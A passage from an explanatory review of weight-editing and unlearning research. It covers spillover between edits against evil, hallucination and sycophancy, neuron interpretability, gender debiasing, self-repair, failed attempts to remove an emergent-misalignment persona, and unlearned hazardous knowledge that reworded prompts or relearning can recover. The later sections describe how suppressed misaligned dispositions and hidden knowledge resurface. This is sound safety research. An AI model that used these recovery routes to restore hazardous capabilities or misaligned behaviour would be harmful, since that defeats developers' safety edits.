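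This description is only approximate for SALVE, which rescales weights instead of projecting out a direction. The rescaling also allows another explanation of the chain saw result. The edit weakens every class's weights on the activations that make up the tower feature, and some other concept that lowers the chain saw score may use the same activations. Suppressing other features that use those activations would help show which explanation is right.

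An editor can separate the three causes by experiment. Suppose deleting a neuron weakens w as well as the intended concept v. If projecting v out of the neuron's vector does not weaken w, the neuron was contributing to both concepts separately. If w still weakens, the editor can repeat the projection with only the part of v that is orthogonal to w. Any remaining drop in w must arise in later layers, probably because they infer w from v.

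### Spillover between traits

Perin and colleagues also measured how each training-free edit against one trait affected the other two, again with system prompts that ask for each trait:

| Model | Edit against | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nothing | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Evil | 0.5 | 93.8 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 26.2 | 1.9 | 50.6 |
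| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 63.3 | 89.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Nothing | 69.9 | 79.9 | 64.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Evil | 0.2 | 69.8 | 37.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Hallucination | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 42.7 | 57.8 | 3.1 |

Every edit lowered every trait, but by very different amounts. On Qwen, the edit against hallucination cut sycophancy from 64.7 to 6.6 and suppressed evil answers slightly more than the edit against evil did. On Llama, the edit against evil barely changed hallucination, while the edit against hallucination lowered evil from 95.4 to 26.2.

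Overlap alone can't explain this asymmetry. A rank-one edit λ u kᵀ changes the reading along w by λ(kᵀh)(u·w), and u·w is the same whichever trait the editor suppresses. But the edits differed in size. On Llama, the hallucination edit was weaker in each layer but covered nearly three times as many layers as the others. Multiplying layers by strength gives 0.51 for hallucination, 0.24 for evil and 0.30 for sycophancy, and the totals for Qwen are almost the same. Perin and colleagues chose these settings to get a strong effect on each trait, so the table doesn't fairly compare how far each trait spills over. A fair comparison would need the same layers and strength for all three edits.

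Some traits may also be harder to change than others. On both models, whenever the edit targeted another trait, hallucination fell less than the other untargeted trait.

All the scores may have fallen partly because of the steering vectors behind the edits. All three vectors came from system prompts that encourage or discourage a bad trait, so they could share a direction for going along with a bad instruction. Suppressing this direction would lower every score in a test that uses such instructions. This is a guess, but the edit against sycophancy had a much smaller effect on questions in which users merely state their political opinions, lowering the sycophancy score from 83.5 to 75.3.

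Scores also vary widely between prompts. The average score of 26.2 for evil on Llama has a standard deviation of 29.4. According to Perin and colleagues, mid-range averages like this often combine prompts that reliably bring out the trait with others that hardly do. So the hallucination edit probably eliminated evil answers to many prompts but left them common for others.

Spillover can be useful. Adding the hallucination edit to the sycophancy edit lowered Llama's sycophancy score from 14.6 to 2.3. But a developer who wanted a model to invent fewer facts and stay just as agreeable would consider that drop harmful.

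### How mixed are neurons?

How much an edit to one concept affects others depends partly on how the network distributes concepts over its neurons, which researchers dispute. Anthropic (2023) stated the standard view at the time, that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs and are therefore the wrong units for understanding a network. One explanation for these mixtures is superposition, in which a network with fewer neurons than concepts puts unrelated concepts on the same neuron because they rarely interfere. Which concepts share a neuron is then close to arbitrary.

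Cammarata helped find the evidence for this view but now rejects it. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature in the image model InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in those neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no second published example.

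He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of those in the new version's last layer were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated concepts.

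Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as separate poles. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These figures depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixing arises this way, as a neuron's job gradually extends to neighbouring cases. In one neuron, a response to the letters "iy" grew to include "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that letter pair. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and advises against treating the percentages as precise.

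Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested related claims on a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in those experts to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. Using short descriptions of neurons, a second model could judge with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task easier. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest, but they accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

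That degree of sparsity may not be typical. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons. This does not refute the claim that each neuron has one main job, since the study measured only how many neurons take part in a prediction. But it suggests that editing one neuron in a large model changes only a small part of the joint computation behind a prediction.

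Other evidence favours working with neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computations as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

In their second article, Shone and Dunlap used the vectors that neurons write as steering vectors. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of them and the tokens their outputs promote. These vectors steered models about as well as methods that require training. An editor might therefore be able to strengthen or weaken a concept by rescaling a neuron's column, with effect only in contexts where the neuron is active. But good steering does not show that such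 an edit would have few side effects.

### What the dispute means for editors

If every neuron represented exactly one concept, fewer weights would be shared between concepts, but editing one concept could still disturb others because the neurons' output vectors overlap. Llama 2 7B has 352,256 MLP neurons, each of which adds its own vector to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. That is 86 neurons per dimension, so their vectors cannot all be orthogonal. The root-mean-square cosine similarity between them cannot be lower than about 1/64.

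The main difference between the two views is where an editor should look for damage. If neurons mix concepts arbitrarily, deleting a neuron could harm a concept unrelated to the target, and tests on related topics would miss it. The editor should therefore split the neuron's vector into features before editing, as PISCES does. If Cammarata is right, most of the damage should be to concepts related to the target. Weakening the Titanic neuron might make a model worse at describing other voyages but should not affect its knowledge of tax law. In a small network, the editor might be unable to weaken the concept of sports cars without weakening the concept of cars in general.

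The existing results fit Cammarata's view somewhat better. When PISCES erased concepts from Gemma, the model lost far more accuracy on related topics than on general knowledge. On Flovik's harder image dataset, babies, boys and girls shared a feature, which is a sensible grouping. The effect on chain saws is an exception. These results also can't easily rule out superposition, because small losses spread over thousands of unrelated concepts would hardly show on a benchmark. A better test would weaken many individual neurons and compare the damage to related and unrelated concepts.

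### Does training cause the problem?

Chindemi and Grewe attribute weight entanglement to how networks learn. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, works backward from an error to find how each weight contributed to it. Training can then change any weight on an active path, whether or not that weight belongs to the function that caused the error. This process doesn't require the network to use separate sets of weights for, say, recognising objects and predicting motion.

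Mixture-of-experts models restrict which weights take part in a computation, but Chindemi and Grewe note that one expert can still contain several entangled functions. They want each reusable function to depend on the same identifiable weights in every context. A researcher would test this by removing those weights and checking whether the function fails while unrelated functions keep working.

Reusing a function across tasks helps a network generalise, so one proposal keeps shared weights but has the network select a few reusable components for each input and update only those. In a first version, called Vector Networks, learned components worked in combinations absent from training. This shows that such a design is possible, but not that it can match standard training on large models.

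A neuron with a clear meaning can still take part in many functions, so Cammarata's finding that networks trained by backpropagation contain neurons he can understand need not contradict Chindemi and Grewe. They point out that an interpretable representation doesn't identify the weights that produce or use it.

### Training a network to be editable

The effect of batch size on Flovik's edits is more direct evidence that training affects how editable a network is. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, went further and trained image classifiers specifically to be edited later.

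Their method, Edit-Ready Training, rehearses edits that move a concept from one class to another, such as reassigning a bird species. Each rehearsal starts with four images of the concept. The difference of means between these and other images, scaled to length 1, gives a direction d. The rehearsal then changes the last layer's weights:

W′ = W₀ + β(e_t − e_y)dᵀ

The first version of the rehearsal removes every class's component along d from the original weight matrix W, which gives W₀. It then adds βd to the target class's row and subtracts βd from the old class's row. For d = (0.6, 0.8) and β = 2, the target's row gains (1.2, 1.6). For an image with features (2, 1), the added term raises the target class's score by 4 and lowers the old class's score by 4. An image whose features are orthogonal to d keeps all its scores. A second version starts from W instead of W₀ and changes only the weights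 on the eight features that differ most.

The training loss penalises the network if the temporary edit fails on new images of the concept or changes predictions on other images. Gradient descent adjusts all the network's weights to reduce these errors, and the program then discards the temporary edit. In this way the network should learn features that make similar edits easy.

Ropinski and Kranz then had language models edit the finished classifiers. Each editor received five or eight images to reclassify and 64 whose predictions should stay the same, but it could only measure the network's responses to them, not see the images. It had no access to gradients and could make at most eight edits. The net score is the share of target images the edit corrected minus the share of other images it disturbed:

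| Task | Editor | Standard training | Editable Neural Networks | Edit-Ready Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine settings | GPT-6 Astra | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Average of nine settings | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Reassign a bird species (ViT-B/16) | GPT-6 Astra | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Reassign a bird species (ViT-B/16) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Fix a confusion between classes (ResNet-50) | GPT-6 Astra | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
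| Fix a confusion between classes (ResNet-50) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Correct misread sketches (ViT-B/16) | GPT-6 Astra | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Correct misread sketches (ViT-B/16) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Edit-Ready Training had the highest average for both editors, about 0.12 above standard training. Most of the gain came from tasks on which standard networks were hard to edit. Edit-Ready Training's lead over Editable Neural Networks, an older method that rehearses gradient steps, was not statistically significant. The benefit also depends on the editor. When two weaker language models did the editing, none of the training methods gave a reliable improvement.

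Ropinski and Kranz left the 8 bird species and 16 kinds of object that the editors would later reassign out of the rehearsals. Otherwise, a network could have scored well simply because it had practised the same edits. Images of these concepts stayed in the ordinary training data with their original labels. The gains on birds therefore reflect features that are easier to edit in general, at least for concepts the network has already seen.

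It is less certain that Edit-Ready Training reduces entanglement. The net score can rise because more edits succeed, even if they cause as much disturbance as before. The finished edits lowered accuracy on the full test set by 3 to 4 points whichever way Ropinski and Kranz trained the networks. However, Claude's edits to one bird classifier were about a fifth as large after Edit-Ready Training as after standard training. Smaller edits should disturb other concepts less, but they did not remove the loss in accuracy.

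## Removal or suppression: whether an edited-out concept comes back

A network usually produces a concept from several places at once, so an edit can stop the concept from showing without reaching everything behind it. An edit of this kind suppresses the concept, which may later come back. Removal also takes away the network's means of producing it. Nobody can tell which has happened just by looking at the weights, so researchers rely on tests:

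| Test | What the tester does | Sign that the concept remains |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Trains a classifier on the edited network's activations | The classifier can still detect the concept |
| Pushing | Adds some of the concept's direction to the activations | The behaviour returns as easily as before the edit |
| Relearning | Briefly trains the network on related material that leaves out the answers | The knowledge returns faster than a new network could learn it |
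| Changing the context | Rewords the question or changes the prompt, format or language | The concept shows in the new context |

After an edit, a probe may no longer detect a concept even though steering can still trigger the behaviour, or the reverse. Suppose one layer writes 5 units along the concept direction d into the residual stream, and a later layer turns whatever lies along d into behaviour. If the edit projects d out of the first layer's output, a probe finds nothing, but adding 5 units along d to the stream fully restores the behaviour because the later layer hasn't changed. If the edit instead projects d out of the later layer's input, adding units along d has no effect, but a probe still finds the original 5. Either edit leaves one of the two layers intact, so further training has to repair only one matrix to restore the behaviour.

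The relearning test needs a comparison with a network that never learned the concept, because that network would also learn something from the new material. Such networks are rarely available, since building a huge set of texts that leaves out the concept and training on it from scratch is usually too expensive, as Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometry of Ignorance*.

### Gender in debiased word embeddings

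Projection left neutral words in Bolukbasi and colleagues' word embeddings with no component along the gender direction, so by its own measure it worked perfectly. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether the embeddings still encoded gender in some other form. They also tested GN-GloVe, embeddings that other researchers had trained from scratch to collect most gender information in one coordinate, which users can then drop.

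They left out words that are gendered by definition and ranked the others by how far they leaned toward "he" or "she" before debiasing. They took the 500 words that leaned furthest each way and had a clustering algorithm, k-means, sort the debiased vectors into two groups by distance alone. In a second test, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words and had it predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. The table gives the percentage of words that each test placed correctly:

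| Test | Before projection | After projection | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 99.9 | 92.5 | 100 | 85.6 |
| Classifying new words | 98.25 | 88.88 | 98.65 | 96.53 |

Gender survives because the projection changes how close neutral words are to "he" and "she" but hardly changes how close they are to each other. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Suppose the first coordinate represents gender, and "nurse" is (2, 3), "receptionist" is (1, 3) and "captain" is (−2, −3). Setting the first coordinate to zero gives (0, 3), (0, 3) and (0, −3), so the second coordinate still separates "captain" from the other two. For professions, the number of male-leaning words among a word's nearest neighbours still correlated with its original bias at 0.606, compared with 0.747 before the edit.

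K-means divides two groups with a flat boundary, so the clustering result means a linear classifier could still predict gender from the edited vectors. LEACE is meant to prevent this, but its guarantee would not cover the nonlinear classifier in the second test.

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that these methods mostly hide bias. They worry less about analogies than about systems that learn from the vectors, such as a program for screening job applications that comes to favour male-leaning words. But some of what their classifier recovered may be the meaning of the words. Erasing every gender-correlated difference between "nurse" and "captain" would also erase much of what distinguishes the two jobs.

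### Compensation by other layers

A deleted contribution can also return within a single run, without retraining. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied how a language model recalls facts. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for a different prompt, another layer compensated, an effect called self-repair. This occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might have trained it to compensate for missing parts.

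McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP layers normally lower the score of the most likely token, which may explain some of the compensation. If an earlier layer adds less to the answer's score, a late layer that lowers the score by less will offset part of the drop.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads. They compared what a head adds directly to the correct token's score with how far the score falls without the head. If a head adds 2 and the score falls by only 1.2, self-repair is 0.8. They found self-repair in many heads of Pythia-1B over a million tokens of ordinary text, and also in other model families and sizes. The repair was imperfect. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no attention or MLP layer after them. There it may come from the rescaling of the residual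 stream before the final matrix, which enlarges the remaining contributions when one is removed.

More recent work on facts is consistent with this redundancy. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall a fact through several paths, and that the neurons on those paths generally represent concepts related to the fact.

Self-repair makes each component look less important than it is. Someone who deletes one layer at a time may conclude that no layer matters for a concept when several do. An edit to a single layer may also work as designed in that layer and still barely change the model's answers. Projecting a direction out of every matrix that writes to the residual stream prevents other layers from restoring that direction, although they may still produce the same answer using other directions.

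### Three edits that failed to remove a bad persona

Narrow harmful training can make a model behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to remove the disposition behind this effect from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Nadaf first looked for its source in the original model, before any harmful training. The model processed the same answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Only the prompt differed, so the difference in activations reflects the description of the speaker. Nadaf computed four directions from these differences for each of four subject areas. The four sets overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would, so Nadaf treats them as a single persona subspace, a small group of directions that all four areas share.

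Adding these directions to the original model's activations caused up to 45.4 per cent of its answers to be broadly misaligned, while adding a random vector of the same size had no effect.

To score the weight edits, Nadaf used ready-made pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same questions and computed

M = average log p(misaligned answer) − average log p(aligned answer)

where p is the probability the model gives to an answer. If the two averages are −40 and −30, the margin M is −10. A successful edit should lower it.

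Nadaf used one edit to test whether a model's misaligned disposition is separable from its ability to portray a bad character, which it might need for writing fiction. Nadaf computed a direction for each, removed from the disposition direction whatever it shared with the ability direction, and deleted the remainder from the model. If the two were separable, misalignment should have fallen much more than portrayal. Instead, portrayal fell slightly more, although the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. This was the least sensitive of the three tests.

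In another edit, Nadaf took three models that other researchers had made misaligned by fine-tuning and subtracted from each model's task vector the part in the persona subspace. That part made up only 0.3 per cent of the total weight change, and subtracting it did not reduce broad misalignment. Where the edit had any measurable effect, it mainly weakened the narrow behaviour learned in fine-tuning.

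In the most informative edit, Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of matrices that write to the residual stream. Nadaf then added the persona direction back to the activations in increasing doses. If the edit had removed the persona, misalignment should have returned only at a higher dose than in the unedited model, and then grown more slowly. It returned at the same dose, 0.15, and grew 1.21 times as fast as in the unedited model. When Nadaf recomputed the persona directions from the edited model, about 97 per cent of what they captured lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared.

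The return at an unchanged dose is expected after an edit to the writing side, because the layers that read the direction are still intact. The 97 per cent figure is more surprising. If Nadaf had projected one subspace out of everything that writes to the stream, nothing would have been left there to find. The direction must therefore have come from parts that the edit missed, or from layers where it cleared a slightly different subspace. The figure measures only where the direction lies, so the edit may still have weakened it.

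The disposition also returned when the context changed. With one kind of prompt, the edited model's margin rose above Nadaf's threshold for a return, although Nadaf tested this at only one dose. An edited model can therefore look safe on average and still misbehave in particular contexts.

### What the failed edits leave open

All three failed edits used the same method to translate persona directions into weight directions, so the failures are not independent evidence. The resulting directions overlapped with the weight directions behind misalignment about as much as chance would predict. Fine-tuning concentrated its changes in a small set of weight directions that the misaligned models share, and Nadaf never edited that set after training. The edits may therefore have failed because they targeted the wrong weight directions, and the failures do not rule out removing the disposition with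 a different weight edit.

Nadaf also tested a single model, fine-tuned only with LoRA, and cites other work in which emergent misalignment largely failed to appear in open models. The scores for the weight edits are all log-probability margins, which can change without changing what a model writes. Nobody judged answers that the edited models wrote. In a related attempt, adding persona directions made the text incoherent at a dose of about 0.1. If that dose is on the same scale, the return at 0.15 might not produce readable misaligned answers.

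### Blocking the persona during training

Nadaf had more success by acting before the disposition formed. Projecting the persona subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, this time judged from text the model wrote. Projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension left the share at 27.5 per cent. When Nadaf projected out the persona subspace only after fine-tuning, as the model wrote its answers, this removed just 36 per cent of the misalignment. Once the disposition has formed, it may also be expressed through other directions.

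The result also depended on where the projection was applied. When Nadaf projected the subspace out of the weight gradients instead of the activations, 26.6 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7 per cent without the projection. Evidently, training can still produce the same effect through other weight changes when changes along one direction are blocked.

The successful intervention also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Its score on that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000, while Nadaf had set a limit of a 5-point loss. The loss matters even though the narrow behaviour was bad advice, because the aim was to show that a model can learn a narrow lesson without the broad side effect.

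Harmless fine-tuning kept its full score of 1.000 under the same projection. Nadaf does not count this as separate evidence, because the narrow score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result. Anything that makes answers more aligned automatically lowers the score for bad advice, so it is unclear whether the projection blocked misalignment specifically or any ability to represent bad characters.

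A similar intervention backfired in an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, which Nadaf cites. Steering a smaller model away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. Their explanation is that steering pushes the component along that direction below zero, and training compensates by pushing it back up. A projection, by contrast, only holds the component at zero.

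### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning methods are meant to make a model forget chosen facts or skills, usually through fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, 14 of 23 models that had undergone unlearning still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before. The usual four-option multiple-choice test can miss this if unlearning disrupts only the model's choice of a letter and not its knowledge. A model may sometimes rank the right answer first only because it sounds the most plausible, so the count could somewhat overstate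 what the models still know.

Shone and Dunlap also found that the methods whose effect generalises appear to work somewhat like a backdoor, with text on the forbidden topic as the trigger. Low scores on that topic are then evidence that the trigger works, but the model may still have the knowledge.

Rewording the questions can also expose hidden knowledge. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on facts about 200 invented authors, then tried to remove the facts about two of them with unlearning methods. On ordinary questions, several methods scored above 0.91 on a measure of how closely the model resembled one never trained on those two authors. With prompts designed to draw out the facts, 72.8 to 84.3 per cent of answers leaked some information, compared with 87.5 per cent without unlearning.

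When Gupta and colleagues asked the ordinary questions in seven other languages, only 2.95 per cent of answers leaked. Testing only with translations would have passed models that failed badly on reworded English prompts. Unlearning may explain little of the low figure, because the model had learned about the authors in English and might have answered poorly in other languages anyway. The high figures for reworded prompts are also uncertain, because an automated judge counted an answer as a leak once its score reached just over 0.2, and a manual check of ten answers agreed with the judge on seven.

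A removed fact may also be reachable through other facts. For example, a model that no longer gives the name of a book's author might still give that author's birthplace. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) introduces a benchmark with six types of multi-step question to test for this.

A measure taken inside the network might seem not to depend on particular questions. Peleg and colleagues compare the activations for a question about a concept with those for the same question without the concept's name. If the network encodes the concept, the differences should point in similar directions across questions. They average the differences within each of ten batches of questions, and one of their scores is 1 minus the mean squared cosine similarity between the batch averages. If two averages lie along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their cosine similarity is 0.6 and the score is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Parallel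 averages would score 0.

Peleg and colleagues found that, in ten language models, the score was on average 0.69 lower for Harry Potter than for invented authors the models could not know. The gap was clear, but they measured it at whichever layer made it largest.

They then applied five unlearning methods to three models and tried to recover the knowledge in four ways. Putting helpful examples in the prompt recovered less knowledge from models with more scattered directions, with a correlation of −0.51. Other internal measures better predicted other kinds of recovery, and whether the relationship was positive or negative depended on the kind. A model that resists one kind of recovery may therefore still be vulnerable to another, and a single internal score can't replace the separate tests.

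### Edits that last longer

Most of the unlearning results concern fine-tuning methods, so they don't show that every edit is shallow. *Mechanistic Unlearning* found that how well an edit lasts depends heavily on how researchers choose which components to change. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that PISCES resists relearning better than most competing methods. The combined edit to embeddings and MLP weights by Suslik and colleagues held up even better.

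These results fit the evidence from self-repair and from Nadaf's edits. An edit should last longer if it changes more of the places in the network that produce the concept, and choosing those places well matters as much as the editing formula.

Another option is to train the network to keep a capability in one place. Anthropic did this with GRAM, a method that directs what a model learns about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language into four separate modules. Deleting a module removed the capability about as well as never training on that material, without lowering general performance. The capability was also about as hard to retrain as in a model trained on filtered data, which is the right baseline for a relearning test. Deleting a module is a simple weight edit, so weight edits can remove a capability if training has prepared the network for them.

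The drawback is that a developer has to choose the topics before training. Ordinary models have no such modules. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), the way they are organised makes it hard to remove one capability without affecting others, and current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

### When suppression is enough

Suppression is enough for many edits. If someone edits a model to be more concise or to stop getting stuck in loops, it matters little that further training could bring the old behavior back. Suppression can even be preferable, because an editor can exactly reverse a partial weakening but not a full projection.

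The standard for edits against harmful behaviour depends on who has access to the weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can stop outsiders from retraining it or changing its activations, so its edits mainly have to survive changes of context. In one such test, Perin and colleagues' edit against "evil" answers nearly eliminated the trait under system prompts that encouraged it. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, so an edit against hazardous knowledge also has to withstand relearning.

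Whether gender comes back in debiased embeddings depends on what uses the vectors. Gonen and Goldberg found gender information outside the he–she direction. A classifier trained on the edited vectors can use this information, and probably will whenever it helps predict the training labels, but a fixed program that reads only the he–she direction cannot.
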